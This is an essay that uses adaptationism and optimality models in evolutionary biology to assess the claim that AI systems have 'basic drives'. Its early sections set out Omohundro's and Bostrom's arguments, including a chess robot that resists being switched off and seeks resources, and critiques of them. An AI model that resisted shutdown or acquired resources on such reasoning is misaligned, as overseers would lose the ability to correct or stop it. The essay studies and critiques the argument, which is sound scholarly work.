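# Adaptationism and optimality models in biology as a precedent for claims about AI drives

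## What is claimed about organisms, and what is claimed about AI systems?

Adaptationism is the family of views in evolutionary biology that give natural selection the leading role in explaining the traits of organisms. Adaptationists often study a trait by working out which version would serve the organism best, then checking whether real organisms have it. Their opponents, the pluralists, put more weight on historical accident and on the limits set by genes and bodily development. Both positions already had supporters in the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, though many people date the dispute from a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin.

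The drive claim about AI holds that systems with many different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as keeping themselves running and acquiring resources, because those means help with almost any goal. Like adaptationism, it is an inference from what would be useful to what will exist. Biologists have been making this kind of inference for much longer, and they have had living organisms to check it against.

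### Natural selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, differences that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring that tend to resemble their parents. The introduction to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses one of Darwin's examples, about wolves. Some wolves have longer legs and run faster, so they catch more prey, starve less often, and leave more pups, which inherit the long legs. There is never enough food for every wolf that could be born, so this advantage matters, and after many generations long legs are the norm, though no wolf tried to bring this about.

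Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring, or of gene copies, to later generations, which can differ from its actual contribution. If lightning kills a long-legged wolf before it breeds, the wolf leaves no pups, but it was no less fit than its surviving siblings. Philosophers of biology commonly treat fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which is there even if the glass never breaks.

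Having more young does not always mean higher fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the example of a bird that hatches a large brood and divides the food equally, so that every chick dies, when the same food would have kept a smaller brood alive. The average number of offspring can also mislead. Suppose one type of organism leaves two offspring in every generation, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but because descendants multiply, after two generations the steady type has four for each founder and the fluctuating type has three, and the gap keeps widening.

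An adaptation is a trait that evolved because it raised the fitness of the organisms that had it. Long legs in wolves are an adaptation if they evolved as Darwin described. Showing that a trait is useful now does not establish that it is an adaptation, because the definition depends on the trait's history.

### What an optimality model contains

Darwin's story predicts that legs will get longer, but not how long. Biologists use optimality models to try to predict the length. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) describes the usual procedure: the biologist sets out the possible values of a trait, works out how each value affects success in the present environment, and derives the value that selection would make predominant given enough time. This procedure can be divided into the options, the currency, the constraints and the predicted best option. The bird with too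 many chicks illustrates all four.

The options are the possible brood sizes, say from one to ten. The currency is the measurable quantity that stands in for fitness, here the number of chicks that survive to leave the nest. The constraints are the limits on the bird, above all the amount of food that two parents can carry. In an invented example, a lone chick has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and each additional chick lowers every chick's chance by ten percentage points. A brood of one then yields 0.9 survivors on average, a brood of three 2.1, five 2.5, seven 2.1 and nine 0.9. The predicted best option is five, the brood size that yields the most survivors.

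Fitness is measured in offspring, yet the best brood size in this example is five, half the largest possible. That result depends on all the model's assumptions. If the biologist counted surviving chicks over the mother's whole life, and a big brood this spring left her less able to raise chicks the next, the best number would be lower than five.

Constraints can matter even more than the currency. Potochnik takes an example from the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues. Kangaroos travel by leaping, and selection will tend to improve their leaping. Even if running on two legs would be better still, the first small changes toward it would make a kangaroo worse at getting about, so running is very unlikely to evolve. A model that included running might rank the options correctly and still be useless for predicting what kangaroos do.

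An optimality model predicts that organisms will have a particular trait if the available options are the ones it assumes, the quantity it optimizes tracks fitness, selection has had time to work, and little else has interfered. The model does not show that these conditions hold, so a calculation of the best brood size can be correct even if real birds lay a different number of eggs. The boldest adaptationists add that the conditions do hold for most traits, but, as Potochnik points out, many biologists who build such models claim less than that.

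### From useful means to expected behaviour

The drive claim has two standard sources. The first is the computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop the following drives:

- to model their own operation and improve themselves;
- to make their goals explicit as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and to act roughly as economists' rational agents do;
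- to protect that utility function from change, and their way of measuring success from corruption;
- to protect themselves from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He was claiming that AI systems have these tendencies by default, which leaves open that designers could deliberately remove them.

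The usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that the robot will act strongly to prevent being switched off, because it would then play no more chess, a very bad outcome by its own values. The robot will also want space, time, matter and free energy, because they are useful for almost all goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) gives a shorter version of the first argument. If your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you "should try to keep yourself from being turned off". The paper concludes that chess robots should be self-protective.

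The word "should" has two meanings there. In the first sentence it is sound advice to anyone with that goal. In the second it reads more like a forecast about robots, which depends on whether the robot represents its own shutdown at all, whether it plans that far ahead, and whether its builders gave it other goals that weigh against resisting. Omohundro meant the argument for powerful systems that choose actions by their effects on the world, which settles some of these questions but not all.

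Omohundro also argued in the talk that competition, in markets and in nature, pushes agents toward rational behaviour because rivals exploit irrational behaviour. But competition corrects only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. He argued that a self-improving AI would look for every weakness it might have, and so would come closer to perfect rationality than any evolved creature.

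The second source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which separates final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it has because they help with something else. Bostrom lists five kinds of instrumental value: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. His *instrumental convergence thesis* has two parts. The first is that attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second, which Bostrom presents as an implication of the first, is that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

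Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals, and so more likely to act on it. The thesis needs this step to get from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will probably do. Bostrom also hedged the thesis more than people who repeat it tend to. Agents that don't value survival for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent with good advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example of doing without intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. When resources are hard to get, acquiring more may not be worth the effort. But Bostrom thought an extremely wide range of final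 goals would give a superintelligent system with mature technology and no rivals reason to acquire resources without limit.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but would not normally be said to have a drive to do so.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak version, that an AI of generic design could end up with the drives he described, and a strong version, that it very likely would. They judged the weak version nearly certain but thought the strong one needed extra assumptions, for instance that the goals of AI systems will be simple compared with human morality. They also tested the thesis against human behavior, noting that many people reject powerful careers and show little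 wish to become more rational.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), gives the most careful division of Bostrom's sentence, splitting it at "implying" into two claims. **Goal Realization** is the claim that attaining any of several values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. **Goal Pursuit** is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values. Arguments about human extinction need a stronger claim, **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these values to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments establish this last claim. He observes that several later writers state instrumental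 convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

Goal Pursuit may not follow from Goal Realization, because Goal Realization considers goals one at a time and an agent usually has several conflicting goals. For example, money helps with a great many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

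The money example proves a little less than it might seem to, because nearly everyone does pursue money. Goal Pursuit is therefore true of money, but it doesn't follow that people will do anything to get it. An argument from usefulness may show that agents will seek something without showing how far they will go to get it.

### The same step in biology

The same division applies to organisms. An animal that stays alive can usually breed again, and one with more food can usually raise more young, so survival and resources raise fitness across a huge range of species and habitats. This corresponds to Goal Realization. The counterpart of Goal Pursuit is that organisms will have traits for staying alive and getting food, which they do. This doesn't imply that every organism will live as long or gather as much as it possibly could. Survival and food add to fitness only through offspring, and beyond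 some point pursuing them takes time and energy away from reproduction. A wolf that hunted all day and night would have no time to mate. An animal that lived to a great age because it never bred would have no direct descendants to inherit the trait.

In an essay for IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, John Danaher compared Bostrom's instrumental values with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks", solutions so widely useful that separate lineages evolve them repeatedly. Eyesight is the standard example. The comparison is a fair point in favour of the drive claim, because in these cases a trait's general usefulness is a guide to what evolved. Danaher also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because natural selection involves one overarching goal in many environments, while Bostrom's thesis covers many possible goals as well as many environments.

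Calling fitness "one goal" can mislead, because organisms do not have fitness in mind. Bacteria and oak trees have nothing in mind, and a wolf hunts because it is hungry. Bostrom's list of motives one might expect in an evolved creature includes concerns about food, air, temperature, injury, predators, reproduction and the protection of offspring, but not the number of gene copies in later generations. Selection favoured ancestors whose hungers and fears happened to lead to descendants. In Omohundro and Bostrom's version of the drive claim, by contrast, the agent itself works out that survival would help it achieve its goals and acts accordingly. How much this difference matters for AI systems that people build and train is a separate question.

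Biology is relevant to the inference expressed by the word "implying", from "this would be useful" to "this is what we will find". Biologists have repeatedly worked out that a trait would be useful, predicted that organisms would therefore have it, and then checked, sometimes by comparing a predicted number with measurements of the animals. Their successes and failures test how reliable the inference is and how much one has to know about the options and their drawbacks before making it. Biology cannot show whether more computing power would help an AI system with its goals, because that is a question about machines.

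## Does natural selection push organisms toward maximum fitness?

Biologists who study animal behaviour tend to assume that natural selection pushes organisms toward maximum fitness, and they build optimality models on that assumption. Population geneticists, who calculate how the frequencies of genes change, mostly doubt that anyone can justify it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Birch points out that if the geneticists are right, whole research programmes rest on an assumption that is unproven at best. But Birch adds that if selection has no tendency to raise fitness, it is less clear why living things are so well adapted.

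### The hill-climbing picture

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape. A population's position depends on how common each gene variant is, and the height of the ground there is the population's mean fitness. Natural selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. The population can get stuck on a low peak because reaching higher ground would mean first crossing a valley of lower fitness. The kangaroos that cannot evolve from leaping to running are stuck on such a peak.

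Wright's picture allows for low peaks, but it also implies that selection always moves a population uphill and that populations come to rest only on peaks. Population geneticists have found exceptions to both claims. Both are also about a population's average fitness, whereas an optimality model usually predicts that individual organisms will have the best available trait. A population can be on a peak while most of its members lack that trait.

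### A fittest type that cannot breed true

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Different versions of a gene are called alleles. Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and a, and that newborns have a fitness of 0.8 if they carry AA, 1 if Aa, and 0.2 if aa. Geneticists call this pattern heterozygote advantage because heterozygotes, the individuals with two different alleles, are the fittest.

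Imagine that every adult is Aa, the fittest type. They mate at random, and each parent passes on one of its two alleles. A quarter of the young are then AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, with a mean fitness of 0.75. Selection now makes A more common, because most of the aa young die. The frequency of A rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation and keeps rising until it reaches 80 per cent.

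| Frequency of A | Newborns AA | Newborns Aa | Newborns aa | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

It stops there because bearers of the two alleles then have the same average fitness. A copy of A has an 80 per cent chance of being paired with another A and a 20 per cent chance of being paired with a, so its bearers have an average fitness of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84. For a copy of a, the sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.84. In general, if the fitness of AA is lower than that of Aa by *s*, and that of aa is lower than that of Aa by *t*, A settles at a frequency of *t*/(*s* + *t*).

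With these two alleles and random mating, the population's mean fitness cannot exceed 0.84. The population has reached that maximum, as Wright's picture would suggest. But as mean fitness rose, the share of newborns with the fittest type fell from 50 per cent to 32 per cent.

Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard real example. *Impact of Sickle Cell Hemoglobin Genotypes on Clinical Outcomes* cites research finding that people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have about 90 per cent protection against life-threatening malaria in childhood. People with two copies have the disease, and *The epidemiology of sickle cell disease in children recruited in infancy* reports that in Africa it is associated with the death of 50 to 90 per cent of affected children before age five.

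*1LocusSim a mobile-friendly simulator for teaching population genetics* gives an example in which people without the sickle-cell allele have a relative fitness of 0.85 in high-malaria regions, and inheriting two copies is lethal without modern medical care. The formula above then gives the allele a frequency of 0.15/(0.15 + 1), or 13 per cent, so about 23 per cent of newborns would be carriers. *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency* reports frequencies as high as 24 per cent in some parts of Africa. The formula gives that figure only if the fitness of non-carriers is about 0.68, so either malaria has been much deadlier in those places or the simple model leaves something out.

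### What Fisher proved

The best-known attempt to show that selection improves organisms is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher wrote that the rate of increase in fitness equals the "genetic variance in fitness". Variance measures how much individuals differ and can't be negative, so many readers took the theorem to mean that a population's mean fitness never falls. Fisher compared the theorem with the second law of thermodynamics.

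The theorem is true, but it concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. The invented gene shows which part. When A has a frequency of 50 per cent, its bearers have an average fitness of 0.9 and the bearers of a have 0.6, so a copy of A is worth 0.3 more than a copy of a. One generation of selection raises the frequency of A to 60 per cent, and the average newborn then has 1.2 copies of A where it used to have 1.0. If each copy were still worth an extra 0.3, mean fitness would rise by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Fisher's theorem gives this figure:

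partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness = 0.045 / 0.75 = 0.06

The additive variance is the part of the variation in fitness that one could predict by adding up the average effects of each individual's alleles.

Mean fitness in fact rises by only 0.05, from 0.75 to 0.80. As A spreads, its copies are paired more often with each other and less often with a, so the extra value of a copy of A drops from 0.3 to 0.2. By the time A reaches 80 per cent, it is zero. As *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) points out in a restatement, Fisher's calculation holds the value of each gene fixed while the gene frequencies change. The difference is small in this example, but in others the omitted part is negative and large enough to outweigh the part Fisher calculates, so mean fitness falls.

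George Price proposed this reading of the theorem in 1972, and mathematical geneticists now generally accept it. They disagree about whether the partial change means anything biologically. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) defends the partial change as a natural way to isolate what selection contributes. He also notes that Fisher never thought fitness always rises. Ten pages after the theorem, Fisher gave an equation for the total change that subtracts terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding.

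Birch objects that the partial change leaves out some of what selection does. A copy of A lost some of its value because selection made A more common, so that loss is also an effect of selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested describing the partial change as the effect of selection in a constant environment, with the other genes counted as part of the environment. Birch replies that when genes interact, selection can't act in an environment that is constant in this sense, because it changes which genes are common. So the theorem guarantees rising fitness only where it was already guaranteed. It also could not show that fitness reaches a maximum, since a quantity that never falls can stop rising before it reaches its maximum.

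### Two genes that interact

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that Wright's picture can fail completely when fitness depends on two genes. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three results from Moran's paper. Allele frequencies do not determine mean fitness. The points where a population stops changing are not, in general, fitness peaks. Mean fitness may also fall from one generation to the next.

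A model simpler than Moran's shows how mean fitness can fall. An imaginary insect has only one copy of each gene. One gene determines whether the insect is dark or pale, and another determines whether it rests on dark or pale bark. Dark insects on dark bark have a fitness of 1, pale insects on pale bark have 0.8, and insects on the wrong bark have 0.5 because birds find them easily. At the start, half the newborns are dark insects that choose dark bark and half are pale insects that choose pale bark, so mean fitness is 0.9.

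Selection favours the dark insects, which make up 56 per cent of the survivors. The survivors mate at random, and their young are equally likely to inherit each gene from either parent. Nearly half the matings are between a dark insect and a pale one, and half the young from those matings have a colour that doesn't match the bark they choose. Mismatched insects therefore make up about a quarter of the new generation, and mean fitness drops to 0.81. Only selection has changed allele frequencies, and it has favoured the better type throughout.

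In this example, mean fitness drops slightly once more and then begins to recover. The example also illustrates Moran's point about allele frequencies. When half the insects are dark and half prefer dark bark, mean fitness is 0.9 if colour and preference always match and 0.7 if they are combined at random, so a landscape drawn from the allele frequencies would need two heights at the same point.

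### Advantages too small to matter

The populations discussed so far have been large enough for luck to average out. In a small population, an allele can become common because its bearers happened to avoid accidents, or disappear because they didn't. Geneticists call this drift.

Whether selection or drift matters more depends on the size of the population as well as the size of the advantage. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober 1994) gives the standard condition. Let *N* be the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed, and let *s* be the fitness an individual loses by having the worse of two alleles. If 2*Ns* is far below 1, the alleles are "effectively neutral". Selection still occurs, but ignoring it would not make predictions about the trait less accurate.

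Suppose the disadvantage *s* is 0.0001. In a population of a million, 2*Ns* is 200 and selection will dominate. In a population of a hundred, 2*Ns* is 0.02. With both alleles at 50 per cent, chance typically moves their frequencies by three or four percentage points in one generation, while selection moves them by about a thousandth of a point. The trait is equally useful in both populations, but its usefulness helps to predict what will evolve only in the large one. The neutral theory of molecular evolution later applied this reasoning to much of the variation in DNA and proteins.

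### When the best option depends on what others do

Longer legs gave the wolf an advantage whatever the other wolves' legs were like, but the value of many traits depends on the traits of others in the population. The best height for a plant, for example, depends on the height of its neighbours, because a tall neighbour takes the light. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that the fitness of a type depends on how common it and the other types are.

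An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no available alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, gives the formal definition. Write *w*(*x*, *y*) for the fitness of an individual that plays *x* against one that plays *y*. Then *x*\* is an ESS if, for every alternative *y*, either

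- *w*(*x*\*, *x*\*) > *w*(*y*, *x*\*), so that *y* does worse against the common strategy than the common strategy does against itself; or
- *w*(*x*\*, *x*\*) = *w*(*y*, *x*\*) and *w*(*x*\*, *y*) > *w*(*y*, *y*), so that the two tie against the common strategy, but *y* does worse when it meets another *y*.

Suppose that each tree in a forest competes with one neighbour, and that fitness depends on their heights as follows. (The numbers are again invented.)

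| | Neighbour short | Neighbour tall |
|---|---|---|
| Short tree's fitness | 3 | 1 |
| Tall tree's fitness | 4 | 2 |

In a forest of short trees, every tree has a fitness of 3. A tall mutant has a fitness of 4 because it takes its neighbours' light, so tall trees spread. Once all the trees are tall, each has a fitness of 2, because it has put energy into a trunk that no longer raises it above its neighbours. A short mutant would then have only 1, so growing tall is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Mean fitness falls steadily from 3 to 2 as tall trees take over, even though selection favours them throughout. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

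In one sense, every tree in the tall forest is doing the best it can, since it would do worse if it were short. Most optimality modellers use "best" in this sense when they model competing organisms. They can correctly predict that trees will compete for light, but not that the trees will end up with more light or more offspring as a result.

In some games the ESS is a mixture of strategies. If two tall neighbours damaged each other so badly that each got 1, and a short tree beside a tall one got 2, then neither height would be stable on its own. The ESS would be to grow tall with a probability of one half, which gives an average fitness of 2.5, less than the 3 that trees in an all-short forest would get. Other games have no ESS. In a biological version of rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads at the expense of another until the type that beats it spreads in turn, and Birch notes that these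 cycles need not bring organisms closer to an optimum.

*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) gives a general condition for a standard class of models. Fisher's theorem, taken as a claim about mean fitness, holds only if the payoff matrix is symmetric, meaning that both parties to any encounter get the same payoff. The trees don't meet this condition, because when a tall tree meets a short one, the tall tree gets 4 and the short one gets 1. Two alleles in the same animal meet it because they live or die together, which is why mean fitness rose in the one-gene example.

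### Grafen's links

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has made the most sustained attempt to justify the assumption that organisms maximise fitness. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (2008), he argues that the examples of falling mean fitness are irrelevant. A biologist who asks what shape of eye is best is comparing eyes that an individual could have. Mean fitness depends on gene frequencies, which describe a population, so whether it rises or falls doesn't show whether individuals have good eyes.

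Grafen's method is to connect two pieces of mathematics. One is a version of an equation that Price published in 1970, which gives the change in a gene's average frequency:

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄*

Here *p* is the frequency of the gene within an individual, *w* is the individual's reproductive success, and bars mark population averages. The covariance is positive if individuals with more copies of the gene tend to leave more offspring, and the gene then spreads. The other piece is an optimisation problem like the one about brood size in the previous section. Assuming fair inheritance and no mutation, and that all individuals face the same problem, Grafen proved four links between them:

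- If every individual has the best available trait, no gene would change in frequency through selection, and no other available trait would spread if it appeared.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best trait, no gene would change in frequency, but a better trait would spread if it appeared.
- If individuals differ in fitness, selection has something to act on, and each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with fitness.
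- If no gene would change in frequency and no absent trait would spread, every individual has the best available trait.

The last link refers to hypothetical genes as well as real ones, so it gives an optimality modeller less than it seems to. In the population where A has settled at 80 per cent, no real allele is changing in frequency, yet 68 per cent of newborns lack the best type. The link still holds, because a hypothetical gene that went along with high fitness would spread. Birch adds the opposite case, a population made up entirely of Aa individuals. They are all optimal and selection has nothing to act on, but half their young will have a worse type. Grafen's conditions can therefore fail in a stable population and hold in an unstable one.

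Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, take the same objection further. The links between selection and optimality would hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and organisms were rarely optimal, so proving the links doesn't rule this out. Grafen had conceded much of this in 2008, writing that the results do not establish when to expect optimal individuals, or even whether to expect them. He thought the results suggested that populations at equilibrium would be close to optimal much of the time, which may be right, but the links alone don't support it.

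### The phenotypic gambit and the long run

Most people who build optimality models leave out the genes and hope, without proof, that they won't matter. Grafen named this the phenotypic gambit, a phenotype being an organism's observable traits. Okasha and Paternotte describe the assumption behind it as an empirical bet that cases like heterozygote advantage are fairly rare, or that selection eventually overcomes them. They find it plausible that the success of research based on the bet supports it, though that support would come from the research rather than the theorems.

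Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman gave a reason to think the bet might eventually prove right. They distinguished short-term evolution, in which selection changes the frequencies of existing alleles, from long-term evolution, in which mutation introduces new alleles and some spread. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman used this distinction to reconcile population genetics with the study of evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs).

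At 80 per cent, A is at a short-term resting point. If a mutation then produces a third allele, B, that gives anyone with at least one copy a fitness of 1, B will spread. The population's mean fitness is 0.84, so while B is rare it increases by about 19 per cent per generation (1/0.84 = 1.19). It eventually replaces both A and a, and everyone then has the maximum fitness of 1. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared this process to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic detail, before reaching a final one.

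Eshel, Feldman and others proved that when a large population mates at random and a trait depends on two genes, any equilibrium that no new allele can invade is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Van Cleve thinks the result probably extends to any finite number of genes. The proof is the gambit's strongest theoretical support because it shows that genetic obstacles need not be permanent.

Long-term evolution toward an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) still depends on the right mutations arising and on the environment staying the same for long enough. Eshel and Feldman themselves warned that a population in a newly colonised habitat, for example, is likely to be near a short-term resting point. Okasha and Paternotte point out that an ESS can exist without evolution leading to it, even if genetics poses no obstacle. If a population does reach an ESS, the streetcar's final stop, the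 result may resemble the forest of tall trees, where competition for light makes every tree grow taller and leaves them all worse off.

### What the theory licenses

Orzack and Sober conclude that population genetics gives no general reason to expect optimal traits, although any given trait may be optimal. This seems right. A biologist who knows only that a trait would be useful doesn't know whether the fittest type breeds true, whether the population is large enough for the advantage to matter, or what happens once the trait is common, and any of these can make a prediction of optimality fail.

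Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal principle and looking for the conditions under which selection maximises fitness. Those conditions may be rare, but some traits do come close to the best available, possibly because the conditions held while those traits were evolving. To test this explanation, biologists would first have to show that a trait is close to optimal, which they can only do by studying the organisms. They could then look for independent evidence that the conditions held, such as how the organisms' ancestors mated or how the trait was inherited.

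## What did the spandrels critique object to, and what were the replies?

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the population geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that many of their colleagues were too quick to call traits adaptations. They said these biologists would think of a plausible use for a trait and conclude that selection had produced it for that use, without testing other kinds of explanation. Both men still thought natural selection was the most important mechanism of evolution.

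### The spaces under the dome

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome built this way has four spandrels, whether or not anyone decorates them. At St Mark's, mosaicists filled each one with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water from a pitcher, who represents one of the four biblical rivers. The figures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

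Biologists now use "spandrel" for a by-product, a trait that results from other traits and that selection did not itself favour. The redness of blood is an example. Gould and Lewontin remarked that even if human blushing turned out to be an adaptation, that would not explain why blood is red.

"Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that everything is for the best and that noses were made to carry spectacles.

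### The reasoning they attacked

Gould and Lewontin criticized what they called the adaptationist programme, which begins by dividing an organism into separate traits and explaining each as the best design for some job. They thought the division itself could mislead. For example, they regarded the human chin, which looks as if it might have a purpose, as the result of two regions of the jaw growing together. Anyone who asks what the chin is for assumes that selection could shape it separately from the rest of the jaw.

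Traits are often less than ideal for their supposed job. The adaptationist then argues that a better version would have harmed the organism too much in other ways, so the trait is part of the best overall compromise. Such trade-offs are real, as the bird with too many chicks shows. Gould and Lewontin objected to treating them as the only limit on perfection, because even a trait's faults are then attributed to selection.

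Gould and Lewontin objected that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists replace it with another. Biologists once explained horns, antlers and tusks as weapons against predators, and later as part of the competition between males. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer explanation might be right, but asked why biologists should always look for another use when one failed. Sometimes biologists had no replacement but assumed that one existed. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in 1899 that the small differences in colour and shape among land snails must be useful. He thought that even where the snails' surroundings seemed identical, there were probably differences in sun, wind or plants too slight for people to recognise.

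Gould and Lewontin also accused biologists of confusing a trait's present use with the reason it evolved. A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it get up from lying down. Even if it did, that wouldn't explain why the legs had shrunk from the longer ones of its ancestors. Gould and Lewontin suspected that they shrank as a side effect of the growth pattern that enlarged the head and hind legs, and noted that biologists could test this with standard methods.

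Gould and Lewontin expected other biologists to object that everyone accepts drift and other causes of evolution besides selection. They replied that biologists accepted these causes in principle but confined them to cases too rare to matter.

Amundson (1994), in *Two Concepts of Constraint*, points out that the paper is commonly misread as claiming that adaptive explanations are impossible to refute. Gould and Lewontin gave examples of refuted ones. They claimed that even after such a refutation, biologists never gave up the belief that the trait was an adaptation of some kind.

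### The stuffed bluebird

Gould and Lewontin's most detailed example was an experiment that David Barash published in 1976. While a male mountain bluebird was out looking for food, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest, then counted the returning bird's aggressive approaches to the model and to his mate. He did this three times at each of two pairs' nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards.

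In the first trial, the males showed strong aggression toward the model and less, but still substantial, aggression toward their mates. Over the next two trials, aggression toward the model declined steadily and aggression toward their mates fell almost to zero.

Barash explained the results as adaptive. Before the eggs are laid, a rival might father the chicks, so a male gains by driving the rival off. He may even gain by driving off a mate who seems to have been unfaithful, if he can find another. Once the eggs are laid, a rival can no longer father that brood, so the male has less reason to attack either bird. Barash concluded that the results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

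Gould and Lewontin agreed that Barash's results were consistent with his reading, but offered a simpler explanation. By the second trial the male had already met the model and may have recognised it as the same fake. Each later stage of nesting was also a later meeting with the model, so the experiment could not show whether nesting stage or familiarity had calmed the birds. It lacked a control group of males that first saw the model after their mates had laid. If those males attacked as fiercely as Barash's had in the first trial, familiarity would be the better explanation. If they mostly ignored the model, Barash's reading would gain support.

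In 1978 Eugene Morton and two colleagues repeated Barash's experiment with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. The males never attacked their mates. The females attacked the stuffed female more than the males attacked the stuffed male. Morton and colleagues suggested that replacement mates might be scarce in their species and plentiful in Barash's, so an eastern male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. They wrote that both sets of results therefore agreed with evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would". Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory was if no careful study could contradict it.

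Someone could have tested the suggestion about scarce mates by counting the unpaired females in each species. Morton and colleagues, however, offered it as a conjecture to explain why their result was the opposite of the one they had hoped to confirm. They also studied a different species, so their experiment does not establish how mountain bluebirds behave. Gould and Lewontin had shown that Barash accepted an adaptive explanation before ruling out familiarity, an obvious competitor, but they had not shown that familiarity was the right explanation.

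### Five alternatives

Gould and Lewontin listed five kinds of explanation that biologists should consider alongside direct adaptation:

- *Neither selection nor adaptation.* If a few immigrants found an isolated population, they may happen to carry mostly one version of a gene, which then becomes universal by drift whether or not it is useful.
- *Selection on some other trait.* In certain mites, flies and beetles, females breed while they are still larvae, and their young eat them from the inside. Selection apparently favoured rapid breeding, because these animals feed on fungi that are abundant only briefly. The mothers' juvenile bodies are a by-product.
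- *Selection without adaptation, or adaptation without selection.* A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread, but if there is food for only as many adults as before, the extra young die and no one is better suited to the environment. Conversely, genetically identical parts of a coral colony can grow into different shapes, each suited to the local current, though selection has not chosen between them.
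- *Several equally good solutions.* *Cerion* land snails on windy, rocky coasts in the West Indies nearly always have white, thick, squat shells. There are two ways for the shell to develop whiteness, two for thickness and three for squatness, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection may explain the white, thick, squat shell without explaining why one island has a different combination from the next.
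- *A later use for something already there.* Many clams have a pattern of diverging lines in their shells. The German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that it usually has no function, since many of these clams live buried or have a covering that hides it. In one species the pattern forms translucent windows, and algae live in the light beneath them. The windows are useful to that clam, but their use cannot explain why the pattern is so widespread.

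### Two meanings of "constraint"

The critique led more biologists and philosophers to discuss constraints, but they did not all mean the same thing by the word. Amundson separates two kinds of constraint, either of which can exist without the other. A constraint on form limits the bodies that an organism's development can produce, while a constraint on adaptation limits how well suited to its environment an organism can become.

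Kangaroos' inability to evolve from leaping to running is an example of a constraint on adaptation. Kangaroo embryos might well be able to develop into animals slightly better at running, but selection would remove these intermediates because they would be clumsy. A breeder who protected them might eventually get a running kangaroo.

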